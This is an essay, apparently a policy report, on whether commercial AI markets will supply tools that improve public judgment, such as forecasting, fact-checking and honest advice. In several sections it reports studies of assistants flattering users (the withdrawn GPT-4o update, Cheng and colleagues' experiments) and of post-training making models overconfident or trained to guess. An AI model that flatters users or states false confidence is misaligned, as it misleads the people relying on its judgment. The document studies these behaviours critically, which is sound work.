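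The usual checks had not caught the model's flattery, which no test before release measured. The update generally did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users' response and released it. By Sunday the 27th its staff could see the mistake. They changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

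OpenAI later called the launch the wrong decision. It promised to add tests for flattery and to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a release. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it also promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

The company fixed the problem within days, without help from any charity, which gives some support to the redundancy objection. But it did so because the flattery was blatant. Automated tests and users' preferences had both favoured the worse model, so milder flattery could pass the same checks and remain.

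### How often assistants side with the user

A milder form was already common. Researchers usually call excessive agreement and flattery "sycophancy". *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measured how often 11 models approved of what users had done or planned to do. The version published in *Science* under the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) added an experiment.

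The researchers used three sets of messages. The first contained 3,027 requests for advice that people on Reddit or professional columnists had also answered. The second contained 2,000 Reddit posts in which people asked whether they were in the wrong in a dispute and the forum decided they were. The third contained 6,560 statements about questionable acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document. Another AI model classified most of the replies. The main measure was the share of replies that approved of the user's action, counting only those that clearly approved or disapproved.

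Cheng and colleagues report that the models approved 49% more often than people did. The figure seems to be the average of three gaps in percentage points: 48 for the requests for advice, where the human baseline was 39%, and 51 and 47 for the other two sets, where it was zero. If so, the models approved in about 87% of the advice replies that took a clear side.

Two details make the result less dramatic. The median model took a clear side in only 885 of the 3,027 cases, though the same pattern appeared when the other replies were counted in different ways. And on the Reddit disputes, the models had to give a bare verdict on people who were all, according to the forum, in the wrong. Random verdicts would have favored about half of them, so the models' 51% could reflect poor judgment as much as flattery, which makes the requests for advice better evidence than the disputes.

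The tests ran from March to August 2025 on models as recent as GPT-5. The version of GPT-4o tested dated from November 2024, months before the update that OpenAI withdrew. Restoring an earlier version therefore probably removed the worst of the flattery but still left a lot. Models released since the tests may flatter less, but these results can't show whether they do.

### What flattery does to people

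Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute that Reddit users had judged against them, then read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, participants spent eight turns discussing a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to treat the participant's behaviour as either justified or unjustified.

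The table shows how far people who got the flattering replies differed from the rest, in points on a seven-point scale.

| Experiment | People | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live conversation about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

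Using a neutral tone did not significantly reduce these effects. Neither did labelling replies as AI-written, although people trusted those replies less. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read flattering ones.

The experiments had no neutral adviser. The researchers acknowledge this and explain that people often took "neutral" replies as approval. In the live conversations, the comparison chatbot disapproved of everyone, including people who may have done nothing wrong. The results therefore show the difference between the effects of flattery and criticism, and some of that difference may come from unfair criticism.

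Participants rated the flattering replies 9–15% higher for quality, and in two of the experiments they were 13% more likely to say they would use the adviser again. This finding matters most for the market, but it has the same weakness. The alternative to flattery was being told they were wrong, so the finding doesn't show that participants would prefer flattery to balanced advice. OpenAI's trial of its update is better evidence on this point because it compared the update with the company's ordinary assistant, though OpenAI published no figures.

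A quarrel with a relative is also very different from a ministry's timetable, but the flattering replies mentioned the other person less often, and a flattering review of the timetable could similarly leave out the contractor's view. The adviser had more influence on people who thought it was objective. That is awkward for a ministry that buys an assistant partly because the assistant has no stake in the ministry's internal disputes.

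### What happens to a model's confidence

Flattery distorts a model's conclusions, and post-training can also distort how confident it appears. A forecaster is calibrated if the events it gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. A language model can express confidence through the number it writes or through how often it gives the same answer to a repeated question, and these two measures can diverge.

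The best-known early evidence comes from OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites it for the finding that post-training makes calibration worse even when it makes answers more accurate. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) still found GPT-4 much better calibrated than GPT-3.5. Among medical exam answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 96%, 93% were right, compared with only 55% of GPT-3.5's similarly confident answers.

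In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation for the damage. They asked models each question 50 times and grouped the answers by meaning. If 35 of the 50 answers mean "Paris", the model's confidence in Paris is 70%. In more than 650 experiments on trivia and mathematics, nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly. Many of the post-trained versions were poorly calibrated, usually because they were overconfident.

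The reason is that the two kinds of training penalise different things. A base model is penalised more when it gives less probability to what its training text actually says. If it puts 70% on answers that are right only 60% of the time, it can reduce the penalty by moving some of that probability to other answers, so training tends to remove the error. A reward for correct answers has no such effect. Suppose one answer has a 60% chance of being right and the only alternative has 40%. A model that gives them in those proportions gets an average reward of 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, while one that always gives the likelier answer gets 0.6. The reward therefore favours a model that repeats one answer as if it were certain.

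A comparison of three versions of Mistral 7B, a small model, fits this account. The base model and a version trained to imitate good replies were fairly well calibrated, but a version trained further on preferences between replies was not. Step-by-step reasoning could also worsen calibration, sometimes by making a model look underconfident. On school mathematics, for example, a base model's most common answer was almost always right even when many of its attempts gave other answers. Larger or more accurate base models were no better calibrated than the others, so scale doesn't seem to change this pattern.

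### Can users rely on the number a model writes?

Written confidence has improved more clearly. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.94 between written confidence and accuracy for five reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, and 0.48 for the other models. The other models also chose a multiple of 5% in 91.4% of cases, compared with 61.1% for the reasoning models. Developers trained the reasoning models with rewards too, so such training doesn't have to ruin written confidence. But overconfidence grew as questions got harder.

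*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang et al., 2026) tested 15 more recent models in July 2026 on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, with a probability required for each answer. Some questions had answers that a model couldn't have known, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Someone who guesses among four options and always states 25% has an expected Brier score of 0.1875, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question, who scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than the guesser. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model newer than several that beat it, with 0.367.

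A single volunteer is a weak human baseline, and the Brier score reflects accuracy as well as calibration. Even so, Claude Opus 4.6 tended to understate its accuracy on all four types of question, so the best assistants of early 2026 were not simply overconfident.

The results were much worse on a less familiar task. In October 2026, *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* tested six frontier models on judging an author's age from a written answer. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to whether the answer was right or tended to be higher when it was wrong. Some models were consistently more confident than others, so stated confidence was better evidence of which model had produced the answer than of whether it was right. This is one narrow task, but the official's questions are often unfamiliar too. She should give little weight to a stated 75% unless someone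 has scored the same model on many questions like hers.

Developers can close much of this gap with further training. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) found that a pretrained model already contained the information needed for a good confidence estimate. After training to report this information, the model expressed uncertainty where it had been confidently wrong, and its reasoning stayed as accurate as before. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models state such a narrow range of probabilities that reward training has little variation to learn from. Before reward training, the researchers trained models to state confidence levels derived from the models' repeated attempts at a question, and calibration improved across 16 benchmarks. They used models that anyone can download, so a frontier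 company could presumably do the same.

A company may have little reason to train its model to admit when it doesn't know an answer. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* observes that most benchmarks give no credit for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". On a question with four options, a blind guess earns 0.25 points on average and "I don't know" earns nothing, so a company that wants to rank high on such benchmarks should train its model to guess.

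### How much ability post-training releases

Post-training also brings out abilities that a base model has but rarely shows. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) measured improvements of this kind in a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. If developers train a model with computing power *C* and then improve it, for example by teaching it to use a web browser, the gain is *C*′/*C*, where *C*′ is the estimated computing power needed to train an unimproved model that performs equally well.

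One example from Davidson and colleagues is Toolformer, a small model that learned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat GPT-3 on some tests of facts, mathematics and dates, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computing power to train. The gain on those tests was therefore more than 20, and the extra training used only about 0.1% as much computing power as the original training. Most of the improvements they reviewed had gains above 5. The range of 5 to 30 that Vaintrob remembered probably comes from this work.

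The table matches four of the improvements to the gap each mainly closes. The matching is approximate.

| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one language benchmark, less on others | 5 to 50 times as much computation per answer | Asking |
| An instruction to think step by step | Over 9 on many benchmarks | 10 times as much per answer | Asking and effort |
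| Training to follow instructions | Over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many other tests | About 0.3% of the original training | Habit |
| Picking the best of 100 attempts | Over 26 on one mathematics benchmark | 200 times as much per answer | Effort |

The figure of 3,900 is plausible because a base model tends to continue a request instead of answering it. Post-training closes the large gap between what the model can do and what it does by default, but it can also open smaller ones by making the model flattering and overconfident.

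Davidson and colleagues worked from published results and ran no experiments of their own. They could often calculate only a lower bound, and they had little confidence in any single figure. A gain of 20 on one test doesn't mean the model is as good in general as one trained with 20 times the computing power.

These multiples are out of date. Developers have since trained reasoning models to work step by step without being told, so a user who adds that instruction today probably gains much less. Later measurements use other units. Metaculus expressed the value of forecasting scaffolds in months of model progress. ffrench-Constant and colleagues ran GPT-5 at three levels of reasoning effort and got Brier scores, where lower is better, of 0.141 at low, 0.117 at standard and 0.121 at high. Raising the effort from low to standard improved the score, but raising it to high did not improve it further,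 so a ministry that always pays for the highest setting may be wasting money.

### Which gaps close by themselves?

Makers want their assistants to give better answers, and newer models do need less prompting. The history of step-by-step reasoning supports this argument, as does the fact that reasoning models are better at stating their confidence in writing. The argument is strongest where users can recognise a better answer. If an assistant answers a request for a probability with "quite likely", or gives a programmer code that crashes, the user will complain or switch to a competitor, so the maker has good reason to fix both problems.

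Users can close most of the effort gap by paying for the slower, more thorough modes that assistants already offer, and general models are getting cheaper. The default setting will probably stay modest, because most questions don't justify an hour of searching, but the official can choose a more thorough one. She can close much of the asking gap just as easily, by adding one sentence to her request. That gap will persist for people who don't know what to ask, because many users who wanted help with a timetable would be annoyed if the assistant volunteered a 30% chance of success.

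Users reward companies whose assistants flatter them about matters they can't check, even when the assistants could give a franker judgment. Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to fix this, and companies that earn more when people keep coming back have a further reason not to. The conclusion is plausible but somewhat too strong. Businesses lose money on late projects and may come to demand franker assistants. People may also like flattery less once they notice it, as the researchers suggest. But both corrections require someone to notice the flattery, and the official who hears 75% may blame the contractor instead of the assistant when her project is late.

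Outsiders could therefore do more good by measuring flattery than by building a rival assistant. Suppose a charity collected the original plans of 200 public projects that have since finished or failed. It could ask an assistant how likely each project was to finish on time, presenting the plan once as the user's own and once as a stranger's. If the estimates averaged 70% for the user's own plans and 50% for the stranger's, and 40% of the projects finished on time, then flattery would account for 20 of the 30 points of excess optimism. The other 10 would have another cause, such as missing information. As in past-casting, the charity would have to choose projects whose outcomes the model couldn't remember.

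## What the market pays for and what it leaves out

Every ministry and company that uses an AI assistant could learn from a test, based on 200 public projects, of how much the assistant flatters people, but none has much reason to pay for one. Suppose the test costs £500,000 and saves each of 1,000 organisations £2,000 by teaching them to ask for franker estimates. The total benefit would be £2 million, four times the cost. Yet no organisation would spend more than £2,000 on the test, and each would rather let the others pay and then read the results. The redundancy objection relies on willing buyers, so it is weakest for tools like this one, which benefit many organisations but each only slightly.

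### Other reasons a good tool may find no buyer

Buyers may be unable to tell good advice from bad. For example, half the AI policy advisers on sale might give advice worth £500,000 a year to a ministry and cost £400,000 to run, while the other half give advice worth £100,000 and cost £50,000. A ministry that could tell them apart would pay £450,000 for a good one. If it can't, it will pay at most the average value, £300,000. At that price the makers of good advisers lose money and leave the market. The ministry then expects only bad advice and pays no more than £100,000.

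Users may also prefer agreeable answers, as the people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments seemed to. Suppose an assistant has 1,000 subscribers who each pay £20 a month, and a franker version would annoy 100 of them into leaving but help the other 900 avoid mistakes that would have cost them £50 each a month. The company would lose £2,000 a month while its remaining customers gained £45,000. If those customers noticed the savings, the company could more than cover its loss by charging them £3 more a month, but people rarely notice the mistakes they have avoided.

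Some customers value a forecast only while their rivals lack it. A hedge fund might make £1 million if it alone expects a bond to fall. If five funds expect it, the price moves before any of them can trade much, and each might make £50,000. The forecaster can therefore charge one exclusive customer far more than it could collect from all five. A warning about attacks on banks, by contrast, does more good when every bank acts on it.

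### Investors and customers for forecasts

Public scores let buyers compare forecasters, and investors have quickly funded the successful ones. Tech.eu's *Mantic which claims to forecast global events emerges from stealth* (2025) reported a first funding round of $4 million in August 2025. In September 2026, two weeks after its system came second in the Metaculus Cup, Mantic announced another $25 million. Radical Ventures led the round, according to CNA, and Microsoft's venture fund and Thinking Machines Lab joined it. Aaron Rosenberg, a Radical Ventures partner who joined Mantic's board, said that companies and government agencies around the world had shown interest and that some already used the system. Mantic would not name its customers, but according to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, it has worked for the British government and gives a large American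 company scenarios of how regulation in its industry may develop.

Rosenberg said hedge funds and trading firms were especially eager customers because they could make money from good forecasts immediately. He has an obvious interest in describing strong demand, but Veniamin Veselovsky, who co-founded a competitor, Preseen, also called hedge funds the quickest buyers.

A good forecaster may be able to make money by betting, without any customers. FutureSearch put $100,000 into Kalshi, a prediction market, and bet wherever its AI disagreed with the price. By September it had made 6% since June, Hindustan Times reported, while one of Preseen's developers had turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. Bettors who lost money get less publicity, so these returns are probably not typical. Such bets also benefit the public, since they push the market price towards the AI's estimate and anyone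 can look up the price. But this happens only if there is a market on the question.

Accurate short-range forecasts are also getting very cheap. Superforecasters can charge more than $10,000 for a forecast and take a week, while FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. Jeffrey Liang estimates that he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on the bot that won the Cup. It beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

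### Where AI companies earn their money

AI companies also sell research products, but most of their effort goes into other work. Anthropic got ahead by training its models for coding early, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*. Most of its revenue comes from businesses that pay by the amount of text its models process. A programming agent that runs all day uses far more text than an official who wants a two-page memo, so the programmer is the more valuable customer.

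The same filing shows that corporate users of Claude who don't write code bring in less than $75 a month each on average (Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*). If 10,000 officials worldwide worked on AI policy and each brought in $75 a month, Anthropic would earn $9 million a year from them. The company took in $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, which works out to more than $9 million every two hours. Ministries might pay much more for a specialised adviser, but even at ten times the price they would be a minor group of customers.

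Competition also pulls the companies towards other work. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the newsletter writer thezvi concludes from the filing that Anthropic's core plan is to have AI automate AI development, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. In spring 2026, OpenAI pulled back from "side quests" to concentrate on businesses and programmers, and closed its video app, Sora, according to The Daily Upside's *OpenAI Touts Early Advertising Win After Buzzkill Cutbacks*.

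Policy advice may still get better. Work on coding and research agents can improve judgment as a by-product, and xAI and Google DeepMind have entered forecasting contests even though forecasting has no obvious group of paying customers. But officials who want good advice on AI policy bring in too little money to set a company's priorities, so they have to depend largely on such by-products.

### Advertisements in the assistant

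OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026. By 31 August they were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). PYMNTS's *OpenAI Says Ad Business Reaches $1 Billion Run Rate* (2026) puts that at less than 2.5% of the company's revenue. It also reports that OpenAI told investors in April to expect $100 billion from advertising by the end of the decade. The Daily Upside mentions a separate forecast of $280 billion in total revenue for 2030. If both forecasts came true, advertising would provide more than a third of the company's revenue.

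ChatGPT shows advertisements on its free version and Go subscription, which together have the vast majority of its roughly one billion weekly users, according to Mint's *OpenAI’s ad business hits $1 billion within 200 days*. OpenAI says it keeps advertisements separate from ChatGPT's answers and that they don't influence those answers. None of these reports contains evidence to the contrary.

Advertising could still change the assistant even if no one sells an answer. OpenAI's announcement describes using the assistant to plan a renovation. A frank assistant might tell someone that a new kitchen will cost more than it adds to the value of the house, and that person would then stop looking at kitchens. If OpenAI's staff chose between versions of the model partly by how much people used them or clicked on advertisements, they could unintentionally make the assistant less frank. This danger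 is plausible but has not been observed. Advertising also pays for a free service, which gives a research tool to many people who would never buy one.

### More readers and less money for fact-checkers

Fact-checking has the best-documented finances of any public-interest reasoning function. In February 2026, 141 organisations in 71 countries answered a survey for the International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026). Audiences grew during 2025 for 62% of them, but 45.3% reported lower revenue, and 76% called their finances vulnerable or in crisis. Almost all (96.4%) let people read every fact-check for free.

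Fact-checking organisations therefore depend on outside funders. Grants provided an average of 46.2% of their revenue, and Meta's fact-checking programme provided 34.3%, down from 45.5% the year before. In January 2025, Meta announced that it would end the programme in the United States. That July, UTS (2025), a university in Sydney, reported that Google had decided to stop funding the fact-checking service of the Australian news agency AAP.

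Google also withdrew its support from Full Fact, a British charity that checks claims and makes AI tools for other fact-checkers. The tools find claims by politicians, group them by topic and match them with similar claims elsewhere. Full Fact (2025) announced the loss in October. Google's support had been worth more than £1 million the previous year, over a third of the charity's income. According to *Cost cuts and new donors help Full Fact weather loss* (Tobitt, 2026), the charity then cut 11 posts, about a quarter of its staff, and now probably publishes fewer fact-checks.

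Sales of the charity's AI tools could not replace Google's money. The accounts on the charity's page *Funding* show that in 2023 a Google charitable fund gave £522,632 for the tools, while sales brought in £10,822. In 2024, the fund gave £443,482 and one customer bought £93,474 worth. Sales had grown more than eightfold but were still only about a fifth of the grant.

AI companies can use much of this work without paying for it. In the survey, 62.8% of the organisations said they did not block AI companies' software from collecting their pages, and only 2.9% had a formal agreement with an AI company. A general assistant may therefore get better at answering questions about public claims by using the work of fact-checkers whose income is falling. If enough fact-checkers closed, the assistant would have fewer recent checks to find.

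Fact-checking organisations are not closing in large numbers yet. PolitiFact's *At GlobalFact 2026, fact-checkers report challenges* (2026) reports that researchers counted 437 active projects in mid-2026, only 27 below the 2024 peak and more than in 2020. Full Fact's total income rose slightly in 2025, to £3,054,478, though this still included £360,109 from Google and its charitable fund. The charity has since won £400,000 from a foundation for the first year of a project to test how accurate and consistent AI models are and how openly they give their sources. But fact-checking is short of money, and it is vulnerable because many organisations rely heavily on one funder. In the survey, 56.9% of organisations got at least half their revenue from a single source.

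### A funder withdraws

Charities are the obvious funders of tools that nobody will buy. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* offered grants for AI forecasting and for tools that support sound reasoning. It argued that AI companies have good reason to stop their models from inventing court cases, but that many subtler errors and biases will remain because they don't hurt sales. Coefficient Giving planned to spend about $8–10 million, about what the 10,000 hypothetical officials would pay for their assistants in a year. Most of the grants would be between $100,000 and $1 million.

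On 25 February 2026, less than three weeks after the deadline, Coefficient Giving announced that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund and expected to support fewer projects than planned. The fund has been inactive since 30 March, so anyone who had planned a forecasting tool around it had to look elsewhere for money. Coefficient Giving still makes what it considers key forecasting grants through other programmes. According to a notice it issued that month, reproduced in CSDE's *Coefficient Giving* (2026), it also offers money for courses and events on AI for epistemics.

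*Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, by a former top forecaster on the prediction platform Manifold, estimates that donors in the effective altruism movement have put nearly $100 million into forecasting. The writer sees no decisions that have demonstrably improved as a result, and argues that if forecasts were so useful, organisations would mostly pay teams to answer their questions instead of paying for more platforms. By the writer's estimate, commercial prediction markets handle something like $500 billion a year, but much of the trading is on basketball players' statistics or the price of Bitcoin in five minutes' time.

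On this view, the tools have few buyers because they aren't very useful. The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute replied that its work had informed some very important decisions and that it advises government agencies and frontier AI companies, but he couldn't give a full account because of confidentiality. He disclosed his interest and said he was uncertain whether the research would have enough impact. Another participant, who works on a platform for social-science forecasts, knew of interested organisations that together spend more than $100 billion a year, but expected the vast majority to do nothing substantive with the forecasts.

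That last remark is more worrying for builders of reasoning tools than the lack of money. AI forecasts remove the cost of human forecasters, but an organisation that ignores a $10,000 forecast may also ignore a $5 one. The critic's evidence suggests that donors should find a decision-maker who will use a tool before paying someone to build it. It doesn't show that forecasts are useless, since better decisions are hard to trace back to forecasts and some of the evidence is secret.

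### Who pays and who benefits

The table compares eight functions. "Gap" means how far current provision falls short of the level that would be worth funding if everyone who benefited contributed. The ratings are rough judgments.

| Function | Who pays | Who benefits | What exists now | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts for trading and business | Hedge funds, companies, bettors | Mostly the buyers | Mantic, Preseen, FutureSearch | Small |
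| Research reports with sources | Businesses and subscribers | Users and their readers | Products from every major AI company | Small in popular subjects, larger elsewhere |
| Forecasts and warnings about AI | Charities and some governments | Whole populations | Forecasting Research Institute studies, some private work for governments | Medium, but secrecy makes it uncertain |
| Advice on AI policy | Ministries, mostly through general subscriptions | Whole populations | General assistants without published scores for such advice | Large |
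| Open fact-checking | Grants, Meta, individual donors | Anyone who hears a public claim | 437 projects, many short of money | Medium and possibly growing |
| Records of who was right in public debates | Forecasting start-ups, for their own use | Readers and voters | Preseen's work on scoring news pundits | Large |
| Independent tests of assistants' honesty | Foundations and universities | Nearly everyone who uses AI | Academic studies, Full Fact's planned benchmark | Large |
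| Help with moral philosophy | Universities and a few charities | Everyone the decisions affect, including future people | General assistants, small research datasets | Very large |

Preseen's scores for pundits show why the public may still lack a tool after a company has built it. The company wants to know which commentators are usually right so it can give their views more weight in its forecasts. Newspaper readers would benefit from the scores too, but publishing them would shrink Preseen's advantage over other forecasters. A charity could use much the same methods to make a public list.

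The gap is largest in moral philosophy because it has most of these problems at once. Suppose an AI helped people decide correctly whether digital minds deserve legal protection. The minds couldn't pay for it, buyers couldn't check the answer, and many would prefer an adviser that agreed with them. General progress may still help, since newer models rated philosophical arguments more accurately in the tests by Cooper and colleagues. But no obvious group of customers would notice if that improvement stopped.

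### Would a commercial tool be good enough in crunch time?

The ministry official could get much of what she needs from products that companies built for other customers. Her question about a rival release within six months resembles questions Mantic already answers for businesses. Banks, insurers and hedge funds also want to know how likely a serious cyberattack is. She might have to pay for a few hundred forecasts and for someone to word the questions, but she wouldn't need a charity to develop a new forecaster.

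A commercial tool would serve her less well if she had to decide how far to trust the company that made it. Suppose an AI company offers her ministry early access to a powerful model and argues that the banks should adopt it immediately. An adviser that runs on the same company's model may be fair, but she can't know this without independent tests. Governments that had to agree on a response would need such tests even more, whereas hedge funds never have to agree with their rivals.

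Crunch time would also raise questions about whose interests count, which a trading firm has no reason to pay for help with. One such question is how much risk the public should bear to keep a country's AI companies ahead.

The neglected functions are therefore more important in crunch time than their share of spending suggests, but most of them don't require a separate system. Commercial forecasters need relevant questions and published scores, and general assistants need independent tests. If a start-up has already spent $25 million on its forecaster, a charity might pay $500,000 for 1,000 well-written questions about AI releases and bank security, then publish how every major system did. The price is invented, but it falls within the range of grants Coefficient Giving planned. The project would also give companies a reason to compete on questions that matter to governments. It would follow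 Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt's advice to work on applications that the market rewards poorly and to demonstrate their value so that the market's incentives change.

This approach works less well for moral philosophy and strategic advice, where there is no accepted way to score answers. Both need research before a company could compete on them.

### Governments and AI companies as buyers

A supporter of the redundancy objection can answer that governments and AI companies are rich enough to commission good advisers themselves, without relying on hedge funds. A finance ministry that fears a banking crisis can afford $25 million. An AI company could lose its business if it misjudges whether a model is safe, and its staff may sincerely want to avoid a disaster.

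Governments do buy some of these tools. One example is Mantic's work for the British government. Cassi, whose system led ForecastBench in July, raised £500,000 in December 2025 and offers to help boards and military commanders with decisions in government, finance and critical infrastructure, according to its lawyers, Mishcon de Reya (2025). A British state fund for national security technology joined a £5 million investment in Refute, which protects governments and businesses from disinformation (NSSIF, *Refute raises £5 million seed round to advance AI‑powered counter‑disinformation capabilities*).

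These sums are small for a state, but they are a poor guide to total spending because governments keep much of their security work secret and the investments aren't purchases of advice. The choice of products is more informative. Disinformation software is meant to protect a ministry from its opponents' false claims, and a forecaster predicts what may happen next. Neither is designed to show a minister that a favourite policy is a mistake. Officials may be less keen on a tool that does, particularly if it leaves a record that could be used in a later inquiry.

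AI companies can use their best models for their own decisions before anyone else has them, so their private judgment may be much better supported than a ministry's. Outsiders can't tell how good that judgment is. The Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive said the institute advises frontier companies on safeguards against AI-enabled cyberattacks, which suggests that at least some of them value outside judgment. But a company that buys excellent advice about its own risks has no duty to share it with rivals or regulators, who may face the same decision a month later.

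Money is therefore the easiest problem for rich buyers to solve. A ministry can pay a great deal and still choose the wrong adviser if no one has published scores. It may also decline to pay for a test whose results would help every other country just as much. Governments can deal with this by sharing the cost. If 20 finance ministries each contributed £50,000, they would have £1 million for an independent test of AI advice on financial crises, two and a half times what Full Fact received for the first year of its benchmark.

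## Did earlier information technologies improve judgment by themselves?

If a good enough product improved public decisions by itself, governments would not need to share the cost of testing AI advice. The redundancy objection comes close to assuming this, because it relies on tools made for paying customers also serving public decision-makers. Printing, cable television, the internet and social media offer a comparison, because huge numbers of people adopted each of them without anyone first making sure it would improve their judgment.

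A new technology can give people access to more information, make their beliefs more accurate, or help an electorate or a government make better decisions. Each of these can change without the others. The ministry official might get in ten minutes a report that once took a month, and still misjudge whether new models favour attackers or defenders. Or she might judge it correctly, but her government might still choose badly because the minister has promised the banks a year without disruption.

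### Printing, prosperity and witch trials

Johannes Gutenberg's printing press started work in Mainz around 1450. Over the next 50 years, printers set up in more than 200 European cities and the price of books fell by two-thirds. Economists who looked for a benefit in national productivity found none, so *Information Technology and Economic Change* (Dittmar, 2011) compares cities instead. It measures their success by population because income figures don't exist for most of them, and because more people died in cities than were born there, so cities grew only by attracting migrants.

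Cities that had a press by 1500 had grown no faster than others in the century before. In the century after, they grew by an extra 0.19 log points once Dittmar allowed for size, location, universities and other differences. That is enough to make a city about 21% larger. Printers might have picked cities that were about to prosper anyway, so he also estimated the effect using each city's distance from Mainz, where the technology spread from. Cities nearer Mainz tended to get presses sooner, but they had not been growing faster beforehand. This method also pointed to a large effect.

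Ports gained most of the benefit. In other cities the effect was modest and could be due to chance. Dittmar attributes this to printers selling books that made people better at trade. The first known printed mathematics book, from Treviso in 1478, was for young people who hoped to become merchants, and hundreds of later manuals taught readers to work out interest, exchange rates and shares of profit. This is probably the best historical case for the redundancy objection, because printers and merchants acted in their own financial interest and their cities seem to have prospered as a result.

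But population growth doesn't show that people's beliefs became more accurate in general, and the gains were uneven. In Germany and the Netherlands, cities with early presses grew more slowly than others between 1500 and 1800, partly because of wars between Catholics and Protestants. Dittmar connects these wars to printing, since print was critical to the spread of the Reformation. In a simple comparison across Europe, the early printing cities' lead in growth shrank from 20 percentage points in 1600 to 7 by 1800, though a larger lead remained after his adjustments.

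Printing also helped spread deadly false beliefs about witches. Europeans had believed in witches for centuries, but large-scale persecution began only in the early modern period. Between 1450 and 1750, authorities prosecuted about 90,000 people for witchcraft and executed about half of them. In 1487 Heinrich Kramer, a Dominican inquisitor, published *Malleus maleficarum*, the first printed handbook for witch-hunters. It described witches as members of a satanic conspiracy and explained to judges how to investigate and convict them using torture and hearsay. Kramer strengthened its authority by including a papal bull and an endorsement from Cologne's theologians.

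Printers issued 28 editions of the book by 1650. Among 553 cities in and around the Holy Roman Empire, the odds of a first witch trial in any given year were about 30% higher if roughly three editions had come out in the previous decade instead of one. This is weak evidence that the book caused trials. The number of recent editions was the same for every city in a given year, so anything else that changed at the same time could explain the pattern. Cities closer to where the book was printed were also no more likely to hold trials. Still, Nuremberg's council consulted the book in 1489, and local authorities in Trier cited it to justify trials in the 1580s.

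How a city governed itself seems to have mattered more. Cities in the Hanseatic League, a trading alliance run largely by merchants, had 82% lower odds of starting trials than other cities. Free and imperial cities, which had their own courts and councils, had almost six times the odds of other cities. The magistrates who started trials were educated men with more information than their grandfathers, including access to a learned, practical and well-endorsed book, but they reached worse conclusions.

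Science benefited from the same presses, and modern science might have been impossible without cheap books. Dittmar cites the historian Elizabeth Eisenstein, who argued that printing gave scholars new opportunities to combine ideas and that printers' workshops brought them together with craftsmen and merchants. But cheap books were not enough, because presses reproduced errors as easily as discoveries. Scientists also needed ways to tell them apart, such as reporting observations in enough detail for others to repeat them. The Royal Society's *Philosophical Transactions*, one of the first scientific journals, did not appear until 1665, more than two centuries after Gutenberg.

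The local market also affected what printers published, so two cities with the same machines could have very different book trades. In *New media, competition and growth*, Dittmar uses records of more than 7,000 printing firms to study the effects of an owner's early death. The firm produced far less afterwards, but other printers entered the business and competition in the city increased for a long time.

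### More channels and the same average knowledge

For much of the twentieth century, American television viewers had only three or four channels, and the networks showed the news at dinner time. People who wanted entertainment usually left the set on and learned about politics almost by accident. Prior (2014), in *From Low Choice to High Choice*, recalls that observers called them a "captive" audience. Cable television and the internet gave viewers far more political information but also let them avoid it.

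*News vs. Entertainment* (2005), by the Princeton political scientist Markus Prior, draws on a survey of 2,358 Americans. They ranked ten kinds of programme, including news, comedy and sport, and answered questions about politics in early 2002. A year later, 1,650 of them answered further questions. Among people with neither cable nor home internet access, taste in programmes made little difference to political knowledge. Among people with both, those who liked news best knew about 27% more than those who disliked it, after Prior allowed for what they had known a year earlier. By comparison, the gap between the most and least educated people was about 9%.

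The table gives the estimated chance that people in each group voted in the 2002 elections to the House of Representatives.

| Attitude to news | Neither cable nor internet | Both |
|---|---|---|
| Among their three favourite kinds of programme | 65% | 82% |
| Indifferent or hostile | 69% | 64% |

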